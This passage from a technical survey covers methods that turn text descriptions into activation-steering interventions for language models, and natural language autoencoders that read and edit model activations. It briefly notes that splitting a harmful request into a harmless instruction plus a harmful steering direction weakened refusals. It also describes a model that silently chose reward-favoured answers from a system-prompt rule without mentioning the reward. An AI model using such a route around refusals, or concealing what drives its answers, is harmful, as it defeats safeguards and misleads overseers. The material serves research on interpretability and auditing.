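With difference in means, the examples determine a direction but not how much of the behavior the user wants. Training a vector on sample responses can determine both. If each sample mentions baseball once in passing, a vector that made the model write only about baseball would have a high loss, because most of the tokens in the samples are about other things. For "be less flattering", the samples show whether praise should disappear or just become rarer, and what should replace it. Changing the vector's strength after training loses some of this calibration.

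Because training is sensitive to details of the text, it can also fit accidental ones. If GPT-4o-mini tends to open its AxBench responses with a summary or use lists, a vector that gives the target model the same habit will lower the loss, even though the habit isn't part of the requested behavior. A single vector has too few numbers to memorize 72 responses, so it mostly fits what they have in common. This limits the effect of an oddity in one response, but not of a habit that runs through all of them.

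AxBench includes a classifier that only counts words, partly to exploit such regularities in generated text. The classifier detected concepts with an average AUROC of 0.914, not far below the best methods, so much of the task can be done by counting words alone. The regularities aren't necessarily accidental, since texts about baseball naturally use baseball words.

One precaution is to have the same model write both sides of each pair, as Yang and colleagues did with DeepSeek-V3.2. The model's writing habits then appear in both responses, so training with a loss that compares them is less likely to reproduce those habits. PSR reduces this risk further when it matches activations, because it compares two runs over identical text. But it still copies every effect of the instruction, so if a model becomes curt when told to be less flattering, PSR will learn the curtness too.

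Reading the training text may not reveal everything a model can learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on sequences of numbers written by a steered model. Within 1,000 training steps, the change in the fine-tuned models' activations was aligned with the original steering vector, though no reader could have found the steered trait in the numbers. This is only indirect evidence about training a vector, because the experiment changed the models' weights instead.

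Inspecting the finished vector doesn't reliably help either. Meek and colleagues used an interpretability method to find the words most closely associated with each vector. The difference-in-means vector for cheating gave "trick" and "disguise", while the trained vectors gave mostly punctuation, digits and unrelated words. One of the trained vectors worked best, but its associated words didn't explain why.

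## Networks that read the description and produce the intervention

Training a single network once on thousands of descriptions, each paired with sample responses, can remove the need to train again for every request. If the network learns how wording relates to behavior in general, rather than just storing one vector per description, it can produce an intervention for a new description in a forward pass, without new examples.

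AxBench supplies about 16,000 training descriptions, each with 72 sample responses. To test whether a network works on descriptions it hasn't seen, researchers hold some out of training and score the steered model on those. They also report held-in scores, which use descriptions from the training set with new user instructions.

### A vector from a sentence

HyperSteer, built by Sun and colleagues, is a hypernetwork, a network whose output becomes part of another network's computation. It takes the description s and the user's instruction x as input and works in four steps.

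1. The target model processes x, and HyperSteer records its activations at layer 20.
2. A second transformer processes the tokens of s. At each of its layers, cross-attention gives every token of the description a weighted average of information from the recorded activations, with the most weight on those that match it best.
3. A small feedforward network converts the final activation at the last token of s into a steering vector.
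4. The target model adds that vector to its layer-20 activations at every token while it answers.

The loss is the same as for a single trained vector, but the gradient passes back through the frozen target model into the hypernetwork. The hypernetwork's weights have to work for all the descriptions. It starts as a copy of the target model with the last few layers removed, so it doesn't have to learn English from scratch. With the cross-attention parts added, the version for Gemma-2-2B is about as large as Gemma-2-2B itself.

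Sun and colleagues also tried two simpler versions. One processes only the description, so it produces the same vector for every user instruction. The other processes the description and the instruction together as text but has no access to the target model's activations.

| Method | 2B, held-in | 2B, held-out | 9B, held-in | 9B, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
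| HyperSteer, description and instruction | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, cross-attention | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

The full version matched prompting on descriptions it had trained on, but on new ones it scored about 0.15 lower than prompting on both models. Those lower scores are still about level with those of RePS (0.606 and 0.892), even though RePS trains on examples of each tested concept.

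New descriptions also seem to need more processing than familiar ones. In a small test on ten concepts, cutting the hypernetwork from 20 layers to 2 lowered the held-in score from 0.733 to 0.707 and the held-out score from 0.623 to 0.549.

Whether one big training run is worthwhile depends on how many requests it will serve. Sun and colleagues estimate that training one ReFT-r1 vector takes about 666 trillion arithmetic operations. They then measured how much training HyperSteer needed to reach the same loss, and divided it by the number of descriptions c in its training set. The cost per description, in trillions of operations, roughly followed

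cost(c) = 88 + 1,521 × e^(−0.0034c).

By this formula, HyperSteer takes less compute per description than ReFT-r1 once c passes about 280. But training it on all 16,000 descriptions would still take as much compute as training about 2,100 separate ReFT-r1 vectors, so it makes sense for someone who expects thousands of requests or can download a network that somebody else has trained.

### Several steps instead of one

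HyperSteer adds the same vector at every token of an answer, although a prompt's effect on activations varies a lot from token to token. FLAS, which Jin and colleagues released in May 2026, moves each token's activation separately and does so in several small steps. At each step a network computes a velocity v(h, t, c), which gives the direction and speed of movement for the current activation h, the time t since the edit began, and the description c. The update is Euler's method, the simplest way to follow a velocity numerically:

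hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) × v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

Here h₀ is the original activation, N is the number of steps (normally three), and T is the total time, which serves as the steering strength. Suppose T is 1.5 and N is 3, so each step lasts 0.5, and the activation starts at (3, 1). With made-up velocities, the edit could go like this:

| Time | Activation | Velocity | Next activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) | (2, 0) | (4, 1) |
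| 0.5 | (4, 1) | (1, 2) | (4.5, 2) |
| 1 | (4.5, 2) | (0, 4) | (4.5, 4) |

The first row is (3, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (4, 1). Keeping the first velocity for the whole time would have led to (6, 1), far from (4.5, 4). If the velocity were the same everywhere, the result would be h + Tv, which is the basic edit with T in place of α.

The network that computes the velocity is about the size of one extra transformer layer. It uses cross-attention to take in the description and self-attention to take in earlier tokens, followed by a feedforward part. The description passes only through the target model's token embeddings and first two layers, which stay frozen. For Gemma-2-2B, this leaves 98 million weights to train, compared with 2.6 billion for HyperSteer.

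FLAS trains on the usual language-modeling loss, with two additions. The first is a random integration time T, drawn from between 0.5 and 2 at each training step, so the network has to produce good responses over a range of strengths. This lets Jin and colleagues use T = 2 for every description instead of searching for the best strength each time.

The second addition is a diversity penalty. For each pair of different descriptions in a training batch, it computes the cosine similarity between their average velocities at the last step. The training objective adds 0.1 times the mean similarity. For example, average velocities of (3, 1) and (3, −1) have a similarity of 0.8 and would add 0.08, while perpendicular ones would add nothing. Early in training, the language-modeling loss only weakly distinguishes concepts, so the network could settle on one direction for all of them. This could easily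 happen because GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses for every concept, and any push toward its general style lowers the loss. A drawback of the penalty is that it also pushes apart the velocities for descriptions that mean nearly the same thing.

On held-out concepts, FLAS scored 1.015 on the 2B model and 1.113 on the 9B model, against 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. Its lead is large on the 2B model but only 0.022 on the 9B model. AxBench doesn't publish its list of held-out concepts, so Jin and colleagues drew their own 100 and took the prompting scores from the HyperSteer paper. On the 2B model, they found that the choice of concepts alone can move the average by almost 0.04 either way, which is more than FLAS's lead on the 9B model.

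### What FLAS's score depends on

Jin and colleagues retrained FLAS on the 2B model with one change at a time.

| Version | Held-out score |
|---|---|
| Standard (three steps, layer 20) | 1.015 |
| One step | 0.837 |
| Two steps | 0.970 |
| Ten steps | 1.020 |
| No diversity penalty | 0.932 |
| No self-attention | 0.969 |
| No cross-attention | 0.109 |
| Layer 10 | 1.044 |
| Layer 15 | 0.946 |

Without cross-attention the network has no access to the description, so 0.109 is roughly the score for an edit that ignores the request. The one-step score is well below the standard score but still above both prompting and HyperSteer's 0.608, so taking several steps accounts for less than half of FLAS's lead over HyperSteer. Much of the rest may come from giving each token its own edit, though the two methods differ in too many ways to be sure. In the standard version, the edits at different tokens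 had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29, whereas adding the same vector at every token would give 1.

The paths also curved in a ten-step version, where activations for every concept first moved in a similar direction and then turned toward a region specific to that concept. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that effective steering requires curved paths. That seems to me too strong a conclusion to draw from the geometry alone, because later layers receive only the endpoint, which a straight line could also reach. The drop to 0.837 with one step is better evidence that the extra computation helps, but it doesn't show that the path has to be curved.

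The number of training descriptions matters at least as much as the design. After training on nine descriptions, FLAS scored near zero on most held-out concepts. With about 1,900, it still scored below prompting. It passed prompting somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 and was still improving at 16,000. Most of the gain came from including the concept more reliably, while relevance and fluency hardly changed. HyperSteer also improved steadily, gaining roughly the same amount each time the number of descriptions grew by a fixed factor, so at that rate each further gain needs many more descriptions than the last.

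FLAS's flexibility makes generation slower. HyperSteer makes processing the user's prompt about 3.5 times slower on the 2B model but adds almost no time after that. FLAS slows prompt processing less, but it has to recompute its steps for each new token, which makes generation 52% slower on the 2B model and 39% slower on the 9B model.

### Regenerating an activation under a new description

FLAS learns from what the steered model writes. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, train a velocity network on activations alone. They take an activation a₁ from text with a known description, draw random noise a₀, and mix the two:

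aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + ta₁

The network receives the mixture, the time t and the description, and learns to predict a₁ − a₀, the direction from the noise to the real activation. After training, following its predictions from t = 0 to t = 1 turns noise into an activation typical of text that fits the description. This training method is called flow matching, and image generators use it too.

To steer, UniSteer moves the model's current activation partway back toward noise under a description of the current behavior, then forward again under a description of the desired behavior. The strength λ sets how far back it goes. For example, if the activation is (4, 2), λ is 0.25, and the velocity under the current description is (4, 2), going back gives (4, 2) − 0.25 × (4, 2) = (3, 1.5). If the velocity under the new description is (4, 6), going forward gives (3, 1.5) + 0.25 × (4, 6) = (4, 3). The net edit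 is (0, 1), which is λ times the difference between the two velocities. In this one-step version, anything the two descriptions have in common cancels, much as it does when subtracting averages of contrasting examples.

UniSteer's training set of about 270,000 examples includes AxBench concepts, persona traits, and data on helpful and harmless behavior. On Qwen2.5-7B, UniSteer raised the average score for persona traits such as evil and sycophancy from 5.1 to 81.8, slightly above the 80.7 of a difference-in-means vector. The gap was much wider on Qwen2.5-1.5B, where UniSteer scored 77.7 and the vector 28.0. These averages leave out answers with a coherence score of 40 or below. Much of the training data came from the same sources as the tests, so the results show that one network can cover many behaviors, but they are weaker evidence of how well it handles descriptions it has never seen.

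A network that takes text as input has an advantage on compound requests. A user can request a warm, short email that mentions "handmade bread" exactly once in a single description, whereas separate vectors for each requirement may interfere with one another. Shi and colleagues tested this on RECAST, a benchmark of instructions with many constraints, and used automatic rules to measure how often the answers satisfied the constraints.

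| Model | Five constraints, unsteered | Five, UniSteer | Ten constraints, unsteered | Ten, UniSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.9% | 14.7% | 5.6% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.0% | 12.9% | 5.0% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.5% | 21.5% | 10.4% | 13.1% |

With ten constraints, UniSteer had the best result on all three models, but the gains were small and the success rates were still very low. A description can combine many constraints in one sentence without the network being able to satisfy them all.

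### An adapter that leaves the description in the prompt

*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) also trains once on SAE labels, but it uses the same edit for every description. The edit is a low-rank adapter, a small set of weight changes added to the attention parts of every layer. The description goes into the user's message, under a heading that marks it as the steering direction, so the target model processes it directly. The adapter makes the model respond more strongly to that part of the message. This is closer to fine-tuning a model to follow style instructions than to activation steering.

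Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO). For each instruction and description, it compares a response y⁺ that includes the concept with a response y⁻ that doesn't. Let ρ(y) be the log-probability of y with the adapter minus its log-probability without it. The loss is

−log σ(β[ρ(y⁺) − ρ(y⁻)]), with β = 0.1.

At the start of training, both values of ρ are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of y⁺ by 20 and lowers that of y⁻ by 10, the bracketed term is 30 and the loss falls to 0.05. BiPO also measured responses against the unmodified model, and it steered poorly. Comparing against the unmodified model may do less harm here because that model also has the description in its prompt, which makes y⁺ more likely from the start.

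MetaSteer's AxBench scores of 1.51 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.52 on Gemma-2-9B aren't comparable with the much lower scores of FLAS. MetaSteer's published figures match the harmonic mean of the three *average* ratings, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each output and then averages. For example, suppose one output gets ratings of 2, 2 and 2 and another gets 0, 2 and 2. AxBench's method gives (2 + 0)/2 = 1. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 2 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.5. Under this more lenient method, prompting scored 1.05 and 1.24 on the two Gemma models, so MetaSteer did beat it, as it also did on all four Llama and Qwen models.

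The adapter also worked on tasks unlike its training data. On all six models, it was better than a specialized method at making the model answer in a requested language. Jafari and colleagues then tested it on two kinds of agent task. In the first, models played simple games about dividing money while steered toward anger, disgust, fear, happiness or sadness. A model scored two points when its behavior shifted in the same direction as people's does under that emotion, and one point when the shift was ambiguous, for a maximum of 30. The second, SocialEval, has 1,210 branching social scenarios in which the model pursues a selfish, antisocial or prosocial goal. The reference columns give the results of each benchmark's existing setup.

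| Model | Games, reference | Games, MetaSteer | SocialEval, reference | SocialEval, MetaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11 | 15 | 40.1 | 43.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 20 | 45.4 | 49.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16 | 22 | 33.7 | 39.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 17 | 45.3 | 50.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18 | 16 | 36.5 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 17 | 38.6 | 42.4 |

The game results are weak evidence because MetaSteer averaged 17.8, while shifts in random directions would score 15 on average and the reference averaged 15.2. The SocialEval results are more convincing, with gains of about four to six points on five of the six models, though people averaged 55.2.

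Adding the adapter changed MMLU accuracy by less than a point on these six models. MMLU consists of ordinary exam questions, so this mainly shows that the adapter does little damage when it isn't being used to steer. Steering with it can weaken refusals. When Jafari and colleagues split harmful requests into a harmless instruction and a harmful steering direction, models complied more often in some cases.

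### A model with a built-in control channel

All these methods add control to a finished model. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, instead trained a 3-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, with a separate control input from the start. The input has 844 units, each representing a group of SAE features with similar meanings. During pretraining, the model received a list of units that were active in the upcoming stretch of text and some that were not. Because the list helped to predict the text, the model learned to rely on it. Information flows from the control input to the text but never back.

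Steering Mancelle-3B means choosing a value for each unit. When example texts are available, these values are again a difference in means, computed on the units' activity. The language interface estimates them from one sentence instead. It converts the sentence and all 844 unit labels into vectors with the same text-embedding model and scores each unit by its label's similarity to the sentence. It then adds a correction that Castillo and colleagues fitted once on other concepts and limited to 32 independent patterns of adjustment.

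On new concepts, the label scores alone were almost unrelated to the values fitted from examples, with a cosine similarity of only 0.03. The correction raised the similarity to 0.41. The low initial figure is striking because a simple feature search works by matching a request to labels.

Although the similarity was still only 0.41, the sentence interface steered the model nearly as strongly as fitted values did. Under an attack that optimized extra input to suppress the concept, the average concept rating was 0.97 out of 2 for the sentence interface and 1.06 for fitted values, and both kept 81% of their original strength. The similarity may be low because many different settings of the units produce much the same behavior, or because the fitted values include incidental features of the example texts that steering doesn't need.

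Castillo and colleagues found that, without an attack, Mancelle-3B steered about as strongly as prompting did on two better-trained models of similar size, though its answers were worse overall. It was better at resisting users who work against the steering. When an automated search added text to the user's message to cancel the concept, the sentence interface kept 88% of its concept score, while prompting kept 26% and 19% on the other two models. The drawback is that the method requires pretraining a new model.

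### From topics to dispositions

HyperSteer, FLAS and MetaSteer all learned from SAE labels. Sun and colleagues list a sample of ten, including "references to Java interfaces and their implementations" and "proper nouns and names". These labels describe things a text can contain, while a request such as "be honest" or "be less flattering" describes a tendency that leads to different words in different situations. Doing well on new labels therefore doesn't show that a network can handle such requests.

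The held-out labels may closely resemble the training labels, because researchers choose them at random from the same pool and SAE labels are repetitive. FLAS's examples include both "numerical references or identifiers" and "numbers and their related formatting in data representation". Castillo and colleagues had to merge 7,208 features into 844 units to get a reasonably distinct set. A network could do well on many held-out labels by treating each one like a similar training label.

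The training responses also teach the network to satisfy a description by working the concept into an answer about something else. If someone asked for "honesty", a network trained this way might make the model talk about honesty rather than be honest. In one of FLAS's own examples, the concept was "numerical references or identifiers" and the question was why stars are hard to see from a city. The steered model cited a US government agency for the claim that 181,000 artificial lights illuminate the sky, and added a $1,200 figure for environmental damage. The numbers look invented, but the answer still scored 1.2, above FLAS's average, because AxBench doesn't rate whether answers are true.

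Another problem with "Be less flattering" is that it describes a reduction. HyperSteer and FLAS train only on responses that include the named concept, and MetaSteer's training always favors the response that includes it. A network trained this way could easily respond to the word "flattering" but not to the word "less". Mancelle-3B is better suited to such descriptions because its control channel can mark a unit as inactive.

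MetaSteer's gains on SocialEval are some evidence on the other side, because its adapter had trained only on SAE labels, and pursuing a selfish or prosocial goal is much closer to a disposition than mentioning Java is. But the target model had the goal in its prompt and could already follow such instructions to some extent, so the result may not carry over to HyperSteer or FLAS, where the network has to turn the goal into an edit. FLAS looks especially doubtful for subtle requests, since its description passes through only two layers of the language model before the edit begins. MetaSteer's scores on a personality test add little evidence, because prompting already scored about 4.9 out of 5, which left little room for improvement.

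The obvious remedy is to add dispositions to the training data, and UniSteer's results suggest that this can work. Its training data covered persona traits and helpful behavior, and it steered well toward sycophancy and similar traits. It also raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 85.9 to 90.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, the best result of any method on that model, although other methods did better on the two smaller models. Dispositions that the network never trained on remain untested. A good experiment would exclude a whole family of dispositions from training, such as everything related to honesty, and then try to steer the model toward both more and less of each, using questions on which merely mentioning the trait earns no credit.

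## Editing a text account of the model's internal state

HyperSteer, FLAS and the other networks above start from a description of the behavior that a user wants. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead produces a description of the model's current state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Its main use is to read what activations encode, including in audits before a model's release. But an NLA can also turn text back into an activation, so a person can change the model's activations by editing the description.

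### From an activation to text and back

An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a prompt with one activation h, from one token at one layer, in place of a word. It writes a few short paragraphs, called an explanation, about what h contains. The reconstructor has the model's layers only up to the one h came from. It reads only the explanation and outputs an estimate of h.

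Training minimizes the average squared distance between the two:

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here z is the verbalizer's explanation of h, R(z) is the reconstructor's estimate of h, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. A gradient can't pass through the verbalizer's choice of words, so the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the estimate is closer to h.

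This loss doesn't require the explanation to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both parts on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 described what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a snippet of text. The verbalizer learned to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to predict the activation from the summary. During reinforcement learning, a penalty then kept the verbalizer's writing close to this style.

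The usual measure of success is the share of variance explained:

share = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If guessing h̄ every time gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the share is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Training on summaries alone gave about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The closest precedent for the reconstructor is HyperSteer, which also turns text into a vector. But HyperSteer learns from the responses its vectors produce, while the reconstructor learns only to recover activations the model had.

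### Steering with an edited explanation

To steer, a person edits the explanation z into a new version z′. The reconstructor converts both, and the difference gives a direction:

Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

h' = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

The second line rescales Δ, so a strength of 0.5 adds a vector half as long as the activation h. For example, suppose h = (4, 3), which has length 5, and Δ = (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. A strength of 0.5 stretches Δ to length 2.5, which makes it (1.5, 2), so h' = (5.5, 5).

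This is much like subtracting the averages of contrasting examples, except that the two texts differ only in the edited words and describe a single moment. UniSteer, from Shi and colleagues, also moves an activation from a current description to a target one, but someone has to supply both descriptions.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried the method on a rhyme. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which the model normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation, and added the resulting vector only at the line break.

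One new ending was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, with about equal frequency. But the edit succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Neither "mouse" nor "house" rhymes with "grab it", so the edit replaced the planned word without producing a new plan for a rhyme.

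The choice of layer may explain part of the failure. An NLA works at one layer, in this case about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the plan may matter more at another. For the older Claude Haiku 3.5, the researchers used an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme plan. Replacing the whole activation with R(z′), rescaled to the original length, consistently made Haiku 3.5 write "mouse", but the same replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6. The edit may also have failed because the plan is spread over several tokens or because the reconstruction is too inaccurate.

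The experiment was meant to check that the explanations have a causal connection to the model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't claim that the method steers better than existing methods.

### Turning a reward into a penalty

In the second experiment, the user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without the system prompt, but with it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

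The explanations did mention it, most clearly at the ">" that closed the tag around the reward rule. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation at that token, so "even is rewarded", for example, became "even is penalized". The verbalizer writes something different each time, so they averaged the vectors from five explanations before adding the result at the ">". They repeated the procedure ten times. Odd answers were more common with this vector than with a random one, and every answer was still a number.

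The reward experiment is better evidence than the rhyme experiment that the edit changed a represented belief, in the loose sense of information about the situation that the model's choices depend on. In the rhyme experiment, the edited text contained "mouse", which was also the measured result, so the vector may just have made that word more likely. In the reward experiment, the edited text didn't contain the new answer, and making the word "penalty" more likely wouldn't by itself change the answer from 42 to 37. The simplest explanation is that the model used the changed information to choose a number.

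The model also gives odd numbers when there is no reward rule, so the vector may have erased the information about the reward without replacing it with a penalty. Comparing it with a random vector doesn't rule this out, because a random vector is unlikely to remove that particular information. A better test would edit the explanation to describe a reward for multiples of seven, then check whether the model starts giving them.

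In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the state at the ">" affects the choice but object to calling it a belief. The state could instead be a representation of the task instructions or a tendency toward a particular output, and the same edit would change the answer in each case.

A change in output also doesn't prove that an intervention changed the information the model normally uses. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives an example from a task where the researchers had already located the part of the activation that tracks the current state. A steering vector produced the intended next state on 64.3% of held-out examples, yet at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in that part.

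The reward result is also fragile. Increasing the reward in the system prompt made even answers more likely, which suggests that the model responds to the reward. But small changes to the prompt also altered the behavior, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't reproduce the setup through Claude's public interface.

### When the explanation is wrong

Explanations often contain false details. The explanation in the rhyme experiment quoted a line about wearing a white jacket, which wasn't in the prompt. For Opus 4.6, a judge found support in the text for about 64% of claims about its theme but only 24% of claims about specific details. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), therefore recommends reading explanations for their themes and checking the findings by other means.

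A false detail, such as the white jacket, doesn't necessarily spoil an edit. If it appears in both versions of the text, most of its effect on the reconstruction should cancel in the subtraction. A more serious worry is that the edited words may change the reconstruction in a way that doesn't match what they mean to a person.

Other researchers tested this indirectly by changing the summaries that an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B starts from. When they ended every summary with a call to destroy Carthage, reinforcement learning removed the sentence within the first 12% of training. False summaries had a much more lasting effect. An NLA that started from almost entirely false summaries ended up explaining 68% of the variance, close to the 70% of an ordinary NLA. But a judge rated its claims 0.7% accurate on average, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary NLA, whose accuracy had fallen from 21% during reinforcement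 learning.

One reason may be that the last paragraph of an explanation usually quotes the final word of the text correctly, even when the rest is false. An NLA trained only on last paragraphs explained 67% of the variance. A good reconstruction score is therefore weak evidence that changing a word elsewhere in the explanation will have the expected effect. These experiments didn't test steering, and results from a 7-billion-parameter model may not hold for Opus 4.6, whose explanations are far more accurate.

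Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested more directly how the reconstructor responds to small edits, using a publicly released NLA. A language model changed one claim in each explanation to something that the original conversation didn't contain. The reconstruction from the unedited text was closer to the real activation than the one from the edited text in 60.2% of 35 cases, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is not clearly better than chance. The reconstruction from the correct explanation was closer in all 320 comparisons with explanations of other conversations. The reconstructor evidently distinguishes between situations, but it may be barely sensitive to a single changed fact.

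The steering formula stretches Δ to a fixed length, so if a one-word edit moves the reconstruction only slightly, the stretching also magnifies any error in the direction. Averaging over several explanations, as in the reward experiment, should reduce the random part of that error.

Some of these problems have partial remedies. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, rewarded true claims and penalized false ones during a short final stage of training, which made claims about the text substantially more accurate. Doing this throughout training made the explanations vague. They also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers of Qwen3-8B, and it became better at detecting a concept they had injected at an early layer. Their reconstructor still outputs an activation for only one layer, so an edit can be applied only at that layer even though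 the explanation can cover information from the others.

The compute needed to train an NLA is another limit. The reinforcement-learning stage for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. However, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that an NLA still works on lightly fine-tuned versions of the model it was trained on. Reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model they tried.

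### Specifying a belief or a behavior

A description such as "give an odd number" specifies what the model should do. "Even numbers bring a penalty" only describes the situation, so it leads to an odd answer only if the model tends to avoid penalties. A model that ignored penalties wouldn't change its answer, and one that sought them would keep choosing even numbers.

To reduce flattery this way, someone would have to choose a belief that makes the model flatter less. "The user wants a frank assessment" would probably work. "This essay is weak" would also reduce praise, but it could make the model criticize a good essay. "Praise will lower my score" might work only where the model expects to be scored. Choosing among these beliefs takes as much interpretation as choosing contrasting examples. One belief can affect many decisions that no set of examples covers, which is an advantage but also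 makes its side effects harder to predict.

The new belief may also be false. In the reward experiment, the system prompt still rewarded even numbers, and later tokens could draw on its unedited parts. This may matter little for a one-number answer, but a longer response would give the model more chances to detect the contradiction between the prompt and the new belief.

Text edits can also specify behavior. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) used them to make Qwen3-1.7B recheck its work less often on math problems. The last paragraph of each explanation predicts what the model will write next. Vitenko replaced that paragraph with a fixed text that predicted either the next step of the solution (the "continue" edit) or a sentence beginning "Wait, let me double-check" (the "doubt" edit). The table shows how often the model's next paragraph expressed doubt after a single edit at strength 0.25.

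| Where the edit was made | No vector | Random vector of equal length | Continue edit | Doubt edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before an ordinary paragraph | 8.8% | 6.5% | 6.5% | 35.1% |
| Before a "Wait" paragraph | 96.5% | 94.1% | 74.2% | 96.7% |

Each edit pushed the model in the direction its text described, though the continue edit left most of the doubt. Vitenko then averaged the continue edits from 35 points in one solved problem into a fixed vector, and added it at paragraph breaks in new problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, this cut generated tokens by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. Asking the model to be concise cut tokens by 34.9% with no clear loss of accuracy. On competition problems, the vector cut tokens by only 14.1% and lowered accuracy by 7 points, perhaps because more of the checks were necessary.

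When Vitenko turned the doubt edit into a fixed vector in the same way, it produced no clear increase in doubt at any of three strengths, although reversing the continue vector increased doubt a lot. The doubt and continue vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.022, so edits with opposite meanings in English gave almost unrelated directions. Rewording an edit also changed its vector, and five paraphrases of the continue text gave vectors with an average similarity of 0.754.

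Vitenko didn't test whether the verbalizer was necessary. The reconstructor might produce an equally good vector from two handwritten sentences, one about checking and one about continuing. If so, this kind of steering wouldn't need an account of the model's current state, and the reconstructor would do much the same job as HyperSteer.

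## Setting where, when and how strongly to intervene

Once a method has turned "be less flattering" into a vector, the user must still choose which layer and tokens to edit, how strongly to steer, and whether to steer every answer. These choices can matter as much as the vector. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model toward conscientiousness. Steering at early layers had almost no effect, steering at layer 15 helped, and steering at some other layers gave worse results than no steering.

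### The usual shortcuts

The simplest approach is to intervene at one layer near the middle of the model. *Right Token, Right Time* steers both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B at layer 16, then picks the largest strength that keeps the text fluent on a set of calibration prompts. For reducing toxicity, it selected strengths of −35 for Gemma and −4 for Llama, although both vectors had length 1, so a strength that works on one model is weak evidence of the right strength for another.

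A search is more thorough but takes more compute. When a judge's scores determine the strength, as in Wu and colleagues' AxBench, any flaw in the judge affects the choice. Zeng and colleagues also searched over layers, and reported that a full search takes about 10 GPU-hours per trait, or more than 500 for all 53 traits on one model.

Sharing a setting across behaviors avoids most of this work. Zeng and colleagues found that the best layers for different traits were close together, so they used layer 20 for every pair of traits. Feng and colleagues also found layer 20 best for 8 of 10 traits in Qwen2.5-7B. Strengths seem to transfer less well. For example, Cui and Chen searched much higher strengths for sycophancy than for truthfulness. FLAS can use one strength for every description partly because its training covers a range of integration times.

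The best strength also depends on how much damage to the answers is acceptable. In Wu and colleagues' tests, raising the strength always made answers less relevant to the instruction. The concept kept becoming more prominent at later layers, but at earlier layers it eventually became less prominent. Xenos and colleagues set a minimum rating for fluency and relevance on AxBench. Once the minimum passed 1.2 out of 2, the benefit of steering dropped sharply, especially for the methods with the strongest effects.

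### Why the right strength varies between prompts

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, studied a simplified language model that has learned its training data perfectly. In that model, steering with a difference-in-means vector changes the probability of each token z to

p_α(z) ∝ p(z) × e^(αM(z)).

Here p(z) is the probability of token z without steering. M(z) is the token's average log-probability in contexts that show the concept, minus its average in contexts that don't. Suppose the concept is enthusiasm, and the next word can be "good", "great" or "magnificent", with M equal to 0, 1 and 2.

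| Strength | "good" | "great" | "magnificent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 42.6% | 31.5% | 25.9% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 13.8% | 83.7% |

As steering gets stronger, the probability of "great" rises and then falls, even though it is an enthusiastic word. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that most tokens follow this pattern, while those with the highest M keep becoming more likely. This may help explain why strong steering makes a model repeat itself.

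The peak also depends on the context. If another prompt starts with probabilities of 40%, 50% and 10%, a strength of 2 already raises the probability of "magnificent" to 57%. The proof relies on unrealistic assumptions, such as each token belonging to only one concept, but experiments on eleven language models supported its predictions.

### Choosing layers without testing each one

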